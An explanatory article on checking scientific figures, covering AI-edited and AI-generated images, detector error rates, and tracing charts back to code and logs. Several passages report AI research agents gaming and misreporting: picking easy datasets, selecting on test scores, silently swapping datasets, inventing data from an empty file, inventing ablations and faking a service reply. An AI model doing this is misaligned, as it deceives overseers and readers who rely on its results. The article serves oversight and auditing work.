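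The authors, Yuling Wang and Xiangdong Mu, acknowledged using an AI tool on the photo. Mu explained that the patient had been critically ill and that the ruler was crooked because the staff were in a hurry. He said the authors had only slightly adjusted its angle and position, without changing any clinical information. He also said that the scale was accurate and that the adjustment had only disordered the numbers, which they could easily have fixed with AI but left alone to keep the data authentic. According to the retraction notice, the tool moved the ruler to the top of the image, which sounds like a bigger edit than the one Mu described. The authors also say in the notice that they hadn't known the journal's rules on image manipulation.

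Nothing in this account suggests that the authors wanted to mislead anyone about the patient. Gizmodo's *Black Gunk Found in Mans Lungs Exposes an Even Darker Side* (2026) notes that neither they nor the journal have said the clinical findings are wrong. But the edit still ruined the ruler as evidence. If the tool had only moved and rotated the ruler, the numbers would have stayed in order. It must have redrawn at least part of the ruler, so the spacing may be wrong as well as the numbers. If the redrawn centimetres were 10% too long, a reader using them would measure every length as about 9% too short.

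As with a restyled chart, readers can't tell where the redrawing stopped. The casts may be unchanged, but the published image can't show that. The original photo can, and Mu says they have sent it to the journal. Even with its crooked ruler, the original is much better evidence than the published image. One reader of the Retraction Watch article suggested publishing a correction with the original image instead of a retraction. That would have given readers reliable evidence, provided the journal was satisfied that the file was genuine.

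The numbers on a ruler are useful to check because they have to follow an order that the image's maker doesn't control. Typefaces are useful for the same reason. Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026) covers a 2019 article in the *American Economic Review* about a work programme in Italy after the Second World War. The journal retracted the article in December 2026 after finding modern text in images supposedly produced in the mid-20th century.

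### Recognising AI-made images by eye

Most of the signs above come from copying or clumsy editing. An image model can generate a whole micrograph with no duplicated regions or patches to find.

Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, tested whether people can recognise AI-generated images of tissue. They used Stable Diffusion, an image model, to make pictures of stained mouse kidney tissue. In an online survey, 816 students at German universities each classified eight real and eight artificial images, shown one at a time. The 290 students who had never seen such tissue images got 54.5% right, barely better than guessing. The 526 with previous experience, whom the paper calls experts, got 69.3% right. They misclassified about 31% of the artificial images and about the same share of the real ones. Ten of them classified every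 image correctly.

Hartung and colleagues trained the model on just three real images for half of the fakes and on 15 for the other half. Participants spotted the three-image fakes more easily than they recognised real images, but they found the 15-image fakes harder to spot. A forger could easily collect more than 15 images, generate hundreds of fakes and submit only the best. The participants had also been told to expect fakes, and most reviewers are not. However, most of the participants were undergraduates, and an experienced pathologist might do better.

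Warning people that some images are synthetic could greatly improve detection. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* cites a study by Tordjman and colleagues in which 17 experienced radiologists identified 41% of synthetic chest X-rays without prompting and 75% after learning that some were synthetic. The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, because noticing a fake during other work is a different task from sorting images known to include fakes.

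More experience doesn't always help people spot AI-made images. In *When expertise fails* (2026), 31 dermatologists looked for an AI-made picture of vitiligo, a skin condition, among three real ones. Trainees found it more often than senior doctors did. The study used only one fake image, so it is weak evidence about seniority, but it doesn't support relying on an expert's glance.

A 2025 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology* by Nadiia Davydiuk and colleagues includes ChatGPT images of materials that don't exist, such as "nano-cheetos" that look like the corn snack. Chemistry World (2025) reports that the team asked 250 scientists to tell real microscope images from fakes, and that even experts found this essentially impossible. The lead author's institute, the Leibniz Institute of Polymer Research Dresden, makes the same point in *The Rising Danger of AI-Generated Images in Nanomaterials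 Science* (2025).

Quinn Besford, who led the commentary, thinks journals and reviewers make the problem worse by demanding perfect images. A few stray particles in a micrograph don't invalidate a conclusion about chains of particles. An overseer who keeps asking an agent for cleaner pictures creates similar pressure, and may eventually get one that a model has altered to look cleaner.

### What detectors catch

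Software may be able to spot fakes that people can't. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of fakes it catches, and its false acceptance rate is the share it misses. Its *specificity* is the share of genuine images it passes.

Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tried three free online detectors on 48 blots made with ChatGPT and 48 real ones published in 2015, before such fakes were practical. Each image showed four lanes. Gosselin then cropped every image to its two middle lanes and repeated the test. These are the numbers of images that each detector flagged as AI-made:

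| Detector | Fakes flagged, four lanes | Real blots flagged, four lanes | Fakes flagged, two lanes | Real blots flagged, two lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 46 of 48 | 22 of 48 | 28 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Hive Moderation | 9 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 2 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Illuminarty | 34 of 48 | 28 of 48 | 10 of 48 | 8 of 48 |

The best detector on four-lane blots caught nearly all the fakes but also flagged almost half of the real blots. Cropping the images reversed many of its results, even though cropping doesn't change whether a blot is real. The detectors and ChatGPT have changed since the test in May 2024, so the exact numbers are out of date. The sensitivity to cropping still matters, because authors routinely crop blots to fit into a figure.

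*SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of nine detectors, using 72,965 real figures from papers and 150,807 synthetic versions made by two image models, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-image-1.5. The set contains illustrations, overview diagrams and figures of experimental results. None of the detectors had been trained on scientific figures, and all missed most of the fakes. AIDE caught the most, 15.26%, and wrongly flagged about 11% of the real figures.

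The highest average accuracy that Hu and colleagues give for an untrained detector is 53.68%, for LGrad. It is the average of 98.89% on real figures and 8.48% on synthetic ones, and a program that called every figure real would have scored 50%. (For most of the other detectors, the paper counts the two image models separately, which lowers the average. The 53.68% therefore doesn't show that LGrad was the best of the nine.)

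Training on scientific figures greatly improved detection. After training on real figures and on fakes from both GPT and Nano Banana, a detector called Effort recognised 98% of the real figures, 96% of the GPT fakes and 93% of the Nano Banana fakes. But when Hu and colleagues trained it with only Nano Banana's fakes, it caught 28% of the GPT fakes. An overseer rarely knows which model made an image, and new models come out every few months.

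Effort's average accuracy fell from 95.58% to 71.60% after very light JPEG compression, and to about 67% with added noise, a score that a detector could get by calling every figure fake. Bik told Times Higher Education that published images have usually lost the fine pixel detail that would help to identify fakes.

Publishers mostly use commercial programs such as Proofig and Imagetwin. These are good at finding reused images because they can compare a figure with millions of published ones, which no human reviewer could do. They are less good at detecting AI-made images. When the image integrity consultant Mike Rossner ran Proofig on the nanomaterials commentary, it missed the fakes. Proofig's founder got it to flag one figure. According to Chemistry World, he said the company tunes the program to wrongly flag very few genuine images, which means it misses some fakes.

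### Why most flagged images may be genuine

The company has a good reason for that choice. Suppose that 2% of the images submitted to a journal are fake and that a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each, far better than the untrained detectors above. Out of 1,000 images, 20 are fake, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 genuine images, so only 18 of the 116 flagged images, or about 16%, are fake.

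In general, if a share $p$ of the images are fake and the detector has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the share of flagged images that are really fake is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)}.$$

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged figures that are actually fake. For "Is It AI?" on four-lane blots, it would be about 4% when 2% of blots are fake. For Effort, it would be only 53%, even when tested on fakes from the same two models it had trained on.

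Checking a whole paper makes false alarms more likely. If its errors are independent, the detector with 90% specificity has a 72% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a paper with 12 genuine photos.

A flag is more informative when the paper is already under suspicion. Gosselin therefore suggests picking out suspicious papers first and running the detector only on those. If 30% of the images in that group were fake, about 79% of the flagged ones would be fake. This share is higher because the detector, though no more accurate than before, has fewer genuine images to flag by mistake.

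Even a correct flag doesn't show that an image is misleading, because a disclosed AI illustration can be legitimate. An ordinary edited photograph can also be seriously misleading without any use of AI. Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist quoted by Times Higher Education, points out that someone may take a real photo and then use AI to sharpen it or fill in a small part of the background. It isn't clear whether a detector should call that image AI-generated. Gu thinks a detector can help to choose which images to investigate, but should never be the only basis for an accusation.

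### Asking for the original files

An overseer can check more directly by asking for the file that the microscope or camera saved. For a western blot, this means the whole uncropped image, including the markers that show each protein's size. The overseer can then find the part that appears in the figure and see what the author cropped or changed. Hartung and colleagues add that an original file with its metadata (such as the device and recording time) is much harder to fake than an image alone.

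In *No raw data, no science* (2020), Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*, reports that he requested raw data for 41 of the 180 manuscripts he handled between 2017 and September 2019. Researchers withdrew 21 of these without sending any data. They sent some for the other 20, but Miyakawa rejected 19 because the data were insufficient. In seven cases, the data didn't match the results in the manuscript. The remaining manuscript went on to peer review, and the journal accepted it.

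These numbers don't show that 40 research teams invented their data. Miyakawa asked for raw data only when the results looked "too beautiful to be true", for example because the error bars were very short for such a small sample, so the 41 manuscripts weren't typical. The same letters also asked for exact p-values and, where necessary, corrections for multiple tests, so some authors may have preferred a journal that asked for less work. Miyakawa thinks some of the data never existed, but admits he can't know how often.

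The request was still useful to Miyakawa as an editor, because he only had to decide whether the authors had supported their results, not prove fabrication. Fourteen of the 40 manuscripts later appeared in other journals. Twelve were in journals whose policies required or recommended sharing data on request, so he wrote to their authors. Ten didn't reply, one refused, and one sent a single sample per condition when there should have been six.

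It makes sense to ask for the original image file before accepting the work, while the author still has something to gain from answering. An AI agent should be able to copy the file in seconds. If it can't produce the original, the overseer should treat the image as an illustration. But an agent with access to an image model could fake a convincing original, so it is best to get the file directly from the instrument or from storage that the agent can't write to.

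### Journal rules and signed records

Journals differ in how they treat AI images. According to Hu and colleagues, major publishers and conferences have begun to restrict or prohibit AI-generated figures. *The New England Journal of Medicine* lets authors use AI to prepare a manuscript if they disclose it. Monnerat writes in *The NEJM Retraction and the Rules of AI in Research* that the editors' note on the retraction reminded authors to disclose changes to images as well.

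Since March 2020, *Molecular Brain* has in principle required authors to deposit their data before publication, including uncropped images of all blots, with exceptions for legal or ethical reasons such as patient confidentiality. The American Society for Microbiology now uses Imagetwin to screen images before publication (*ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*).

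A disclosure rule depends on authors knowing about it and telling the truth. In *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals*, Li (2026) proposes that scientists document where an image came from as carefully as they document their data. They would state whether the image is a direct observation, a simulation or an illustration, and whether AI generated or changed any of it.

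Software can record some of this automatically. Hartung and colleagues recommend C2PA, a technical standard for signed records of an image's history. A camera or editing program that supports it attaches a list of what it did and a digital fingerprint calculated from the image, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature. If someone later changes the pixels without adding a new record, the fingerprint no longer matches. If both the camera and the AI tool had supported the standard, the photo could have reached the journal with a record of the edit to the ruler.

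A valid signature shows which device or program signed the file and that nobody has changed the image since, but not that the microscope slide came from the experiment named in the caption. A camera can also add a valid signature to a photo of a screen showing a fake image. A missing signature proves very little, because many instruments don't sign their files and converting a file can remove the signature.

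## Tracing a figure back to code and logs

A chart can match its data file perfectly even if the agent invented the data or saved only its best run. To catch this, a reviewer needs the code the agent ran and the logs that list each run and its results. There, the reviewer may find runs that the agent left out or data that it swapped, or may find no trace of an experiment that the paper describes.

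### An invented task for two research systems

The main experiment on what code and logs reveal is in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, by Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah. They studied Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist, two open-source systems that take a machine learning project from idea to paper. The researchers invented a task because models may have seen any real one in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. A rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles, a red fourth shape, an even number of squares, and a triangle before the first circle. The researchers tested both systems for four failures.

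The first was choosing easy tests. Each system could pick four of 20 randomly named datasets. In over 80% of its selections, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist chose about evenly across five difficulty levels until the list included the best known score for each dataset, which revealed how hard it was. It then made 47% of its choices from the easiest level, up from 18%.

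The second was data leakage, such as training on the test data. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. They found no clear case of leakage. But The AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs, after cutting down the dataset it was given or making its own. Both systems often cut down or replaced the dataset without mentioning it in the paper. A chart of one of those 100% results would be correctly drawn from a real results file.

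To test for misuse of metrics, the researchers defined two equally reasonable accuracy scores and corrupted the test data so that one looked worse. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which score the prompt listed first. When that was the shape-weighted score, it reported only that one, even if the other looked better. The AI Scientist often reported neither score but something else, such as its training loss. The reporting was careless, but the researchers found no evidence that either system was deliberately picking the better score.

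The last failure was using test results to choose what to report. The researchers took five candidate results from each project, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, and then reversed only the test scores. A system that ignored the test scores would have kept choosing as before. Agent Laboratory picked the candidate with the best training and validation scores 78.5% of the time before the change and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist's share fell from 82% to 31.5%, and after the change it picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores nearly half the time. Both systems use a language model to score the candidates, and its input includes the test scores.

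Selecting on test scores inflates the winner's score for the same reason that plotting the best of five runs does. The experiment doesn't measure the size of this inflation because the reversed scores were artificial.

### Auditing with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues next checked whether an auditor could catch these failures. The auditor was a language model with written rules for recognising each one. It read either the finished paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. Half of the projects had the failure in question, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

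In the first version of the study, from 2025, the auditor was right 51% of the time from the paper alone and 74% with the logs and code. The version published in October 2026 gives 53.7% and 81.5%, and these are the numbers to use. They don't show that auditors improved in a year, because the test changed. The new version adds a fifth category for the swapped and cut-down datasets that turned up in the leakage experiment. (It gives the sample size as 200, but 53.7% can't be a share of 200 yes-or-no verdicts. The first version had 200 projects per category, and five times that would fit both percentages.)

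The new version also gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The auditor scored 0.42 with the paper alone and 0.81 when it also had the logs and code. Together with the accuracies, these scores imply that with the paper alone it caught about a third of the failures and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound projects. With the logs and code, it caught nearly four in five failures and wrongly flagged about one in six sound projects. But if only one project in ten were flawed, about two thirds of its alarms would be false even with the logs and code.

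The test was also easier for the auditor than real work would be. The systems hadn't leaked data or clearly misused metrics on their own, so the researchers altered projects to add those failures, which left evidence in the records. They also wrote the detection rules for these particular failures. An auditor would probably do worse at finding a failure nobody had anticipated.

### Error rates in AI-run research

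Most measurements of AI-run research count wrong numbers rather than wrong figures. They still matter here, because a chart would display the same numbers.

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tried the first version of The AI Scientist on twelve ideas about recommender systems. Coding errors stopped five of them. The other seven became papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. Seven papers are too few to establish a rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 90%), and the system used GPT-4o, which is long out of date.

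Newer agents also report unsupported numbers, but most of these come from the wrong place in the agent's own files. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the benchmark's integrity check. That pass rate depends on the judge, since a second judge using a different model passed twice as many of the 30 submissions it graded. The researchers then traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

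Agents are more likely to invent data when they have none. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, gave seven models 33 tasks that nobody could complete honestly, for example because the data file was empty. The correct response was to say so and stop. Of 231 runs, 15.6% ended in clear misconduct, or 34.2% counting runs that were otherwise flawed. The researchers designed every task as a trap, so these rates don't show how often ordinary AI research goes wrong. In one task, Claude 4.6 Sonnet received a sensor file with nine column headings and no data. It reported loading 2,400 rows and wrote a maintenance schedule for four machines.

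The paper's summary says that all seven models made up data in the missing-data tasks, but in repeated runs they did so in only 36 of 63. In 13 of the 63 runs, the model made up data without disclosing it. The prompt had forbidden the models to stop or report failure. When the researchers removed that instruction, the models made up data in 35 runs but failed to disclose it in only two. So telling an agent that it may give up probably won't stop it from making up data, but it makes the agent much more likely to disclose it.

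Only a few results concern figures themselves. Beel and colleagues found structural faults in four of the seven papers, but that category includes unfinished sections as well as missing, misplaced and repeated figures. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* gives examples from two of its system's three papers where the text reports findings that aren't evident from the figures. An overseer can catch this by looking at the figures. The same two papers also describe extra experiments that the system never ran, and to catch those the overseer needs the result files.

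Review can encourage fabrication. When an AI reviewer criticized a Jr. AI Scientist draft for having too few ablation studies, the writing agent often invented some, and its review score went up. The team reduced the problem by telling the agent not to invent results and giving it clearer summaries of the real ones, but some inventions remained. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an adversarial study in which agents wrote papers without running real experiments, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them.

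### The tracing procedure

To trace a chart of results, a reviewer can work through five steps:

1. Obtain the frozen data, the plotting script and a list of every run, including failed and abandoned ones. "Frozen" means a copy that nobody can change during the review.
2. Regenerate the figure in a clean environment, such as a new container with only the frozen files and the software the script needs.
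3. Compare the new figure with the published one.
4. Match each plotted value to a log entry for the right method, dataset, metric and run.
5. Check a random sample of the raw results behind those entries.

The clean environment matters because an agent's working folder fills up with old versions of files. A script might load last week's results, or crash and leave yesterday's figure in place. In an empty container, the script either draws the figure from the frozen files or fails visibly.

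Tracing works only for figures drawn by code. *Spark-to-Paper* (2026) describes a system that writes whole papers. The system sensibly plots measured results directly from the data and uses image models only for explanatory figures.

In the fourth step, the reviewer should find the number in the files and check what it refers to there. A 74 in the log might be a validation score or a task number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a search for the number alone accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. Their own program also compares the words around each number with the description of the run. It certified 85 numbers, and people agreed that 78 of them were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it checked, and people could trace most of the rest. When a number has no obvious match, the reviewer should ask the agent for its source before concluding that it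 is false.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a software audit that compared a generated report's metrics, parameters and figure placement with the code and source data. The audit found no substantive mismatch, but the paper says this check doesn't replace a separate audit of the claims.

### Six runs in the log, two in the chart

Suppose an overseer applies the procedure to the invented bar chart, in which the new method solves 74% of tasks and the baseline 71%. The script loads `results.csv`, which has 400 rows. In a clean container it draws the same two bars, at the same heights. The agent's log contains these runs:

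```
run  method       solved  tasks  in chart
1    baseline     142     200    yes
2    new method   141     200    no
3    new method   144     200    no
4    new method   140     200    no
5    new method   148     200    yes
6    new method   142     200    no
```

Both bars match a log entry, so an overseer who checked only the plotted values would approve the chart. But the chart leaves out the other four rows of the log, which are all runs of the new method. The new method's five runs average 143 tasks, or 71.5%, which shrinks its lead from three points to half a point. The baseline has only one run, so even that half point is weak evidence of a real difference. A better chart would show five runs of each method as separate dots, which would require running the baseline four more times.

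Checking the figure against the checklist in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) would also have caught this. The checklist specifies at least three seeds (separate runs with different random starting points) with error bars, a figure drawn from the results file, and uncropped axes. According to the checklist, the write-up loses half its score if a seed count or source contradicts the logs.

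The agent might also have left the four runs off its list. In that case, the overseer can look for records that the agent doesn't control, such as the model provider's bill. Six runs of 200 tasks need 1,200 attempts, while the two runs in the chart need only 400.

The last step is to check some raw results by reading the new method's actual answers and testing them again. Six false passes would be enough to wipe out its lead in the chart. If $k$ of $N$ recorded passes are false and the overseer checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is

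$$\binom{N-k}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

With six false passes among 148, a sample of 30 misses all six about 25% of the time, and a sample of 58 misses them about 5% of the time. A much smaller sample would be enough if the agent had invented the entire run.

### Why a chart needs a dated source

Many charts compare an agent's result with numbers published elsewhere, and those can change within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a report in *Fortune*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. These are some of the scores that changed (times are US Eastern):

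| | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's own score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, stayed at 97.6%. Its lead over Fable 5.1 was therefore 9.8 points in the first copy, 19.6 in the second and 14.6 the next day. An agent that plotted any of these leads could truthfully cite OpenAI's announcement. A reviewer who checked the afternoon's chart against the page a day later would find a mismatch and might wrongly blame the agent.

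OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Two Anthropic models gained between 1.5 and 2 points on a health test, so not every change favoured Astra. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said late changes are common, but he would like companies to report what changed in the assessment when they revise a score.

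The source line of a chart should therefore include the date and time the agent read the number, a saved copy of the page, and the test settings. The live post listed Astra's score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 as 99.99%, while the organisation behind the test measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set. Both of the organisation's scores are correct, but a chart that mixed scores from different sets of tools would be badly misleading.

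### Costs and limits

The records are often missing, since most of the systems that Ding and colleagues reviewed don't release seeds or execution traces. Companies may also refuse to share the logs of proprietary systems. When logs exist, they can be far too long to read. Luo and colleagues suggest giving them to an AI auditor, but this isn't reliable enough to replace a person. When Yang and colleagues had a language model grade their runs using a checklist for each task, its accuracy stayed below 85%, even with the full trace. To check a single chart, a person can search the log for the start of each run and for the plotted values, and skip most of the rest.

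Regenerating a chart from saved results takes seconds, but repeating the experiments can take as much time and computing as the original project. A rerun won't give exactly the same score, either. The new method's five runs in the example range from 70% to 74%, so a new run at 71% wouldn't show that anyone had invented the 74%. It usually makes more sense to rerun a few tasks and save full reruns for results that would change an important decision.

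Wrong code can also give the same result on every run. Jr. AI Scientist worked on a method for telling familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. The test put the two kinds in separate batches, and the agent's code adjusted each image's score using the statistics of its batch. Those statistics depended on which kind of image the batch contained, so the adjustment could improve the test result without improving the method. Every rerun would repeat the gain, and the chart would match the log. The team says that a human expert would spot the mistake immediately, but an overseer from another field might not. Mixing the two kinds of image in each batch would be a good check, because a false gain should then disappear.

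Beel and colleagues describe a simpler case. The AI Scientist was supposed to compare four values of a setting, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept the setting at 2 throughout. It also failed to rerun the baseline, so the new method seemed better than the old one, although the design made that impossible. To find this kind of error, someone has to read the code and compare it with the experiment described in the paper.

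Records written by the system under review are the hardest to trust. In one SciIntegrity-Bench task, Qwen had no key for the online service it was supposed to use. It made up a reply from the service, including a message ID and usage statistics, and wrote its report as if the call had worked. A reviewer reading the saved reply would have had no reason to doubt it, but the service's own records would have shown no such call.

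It is therefore best to have the logs written by software the agent can't alter, such as its job scheduler, and to keep the original data where the agent can only read it. In the task with the empty sensor file, the script that invented the data was named and laid out like an ordinary preprocessing step, and the output included a message that 2,400 rows had loaded. The overseer could have found the problem by opening the original file.
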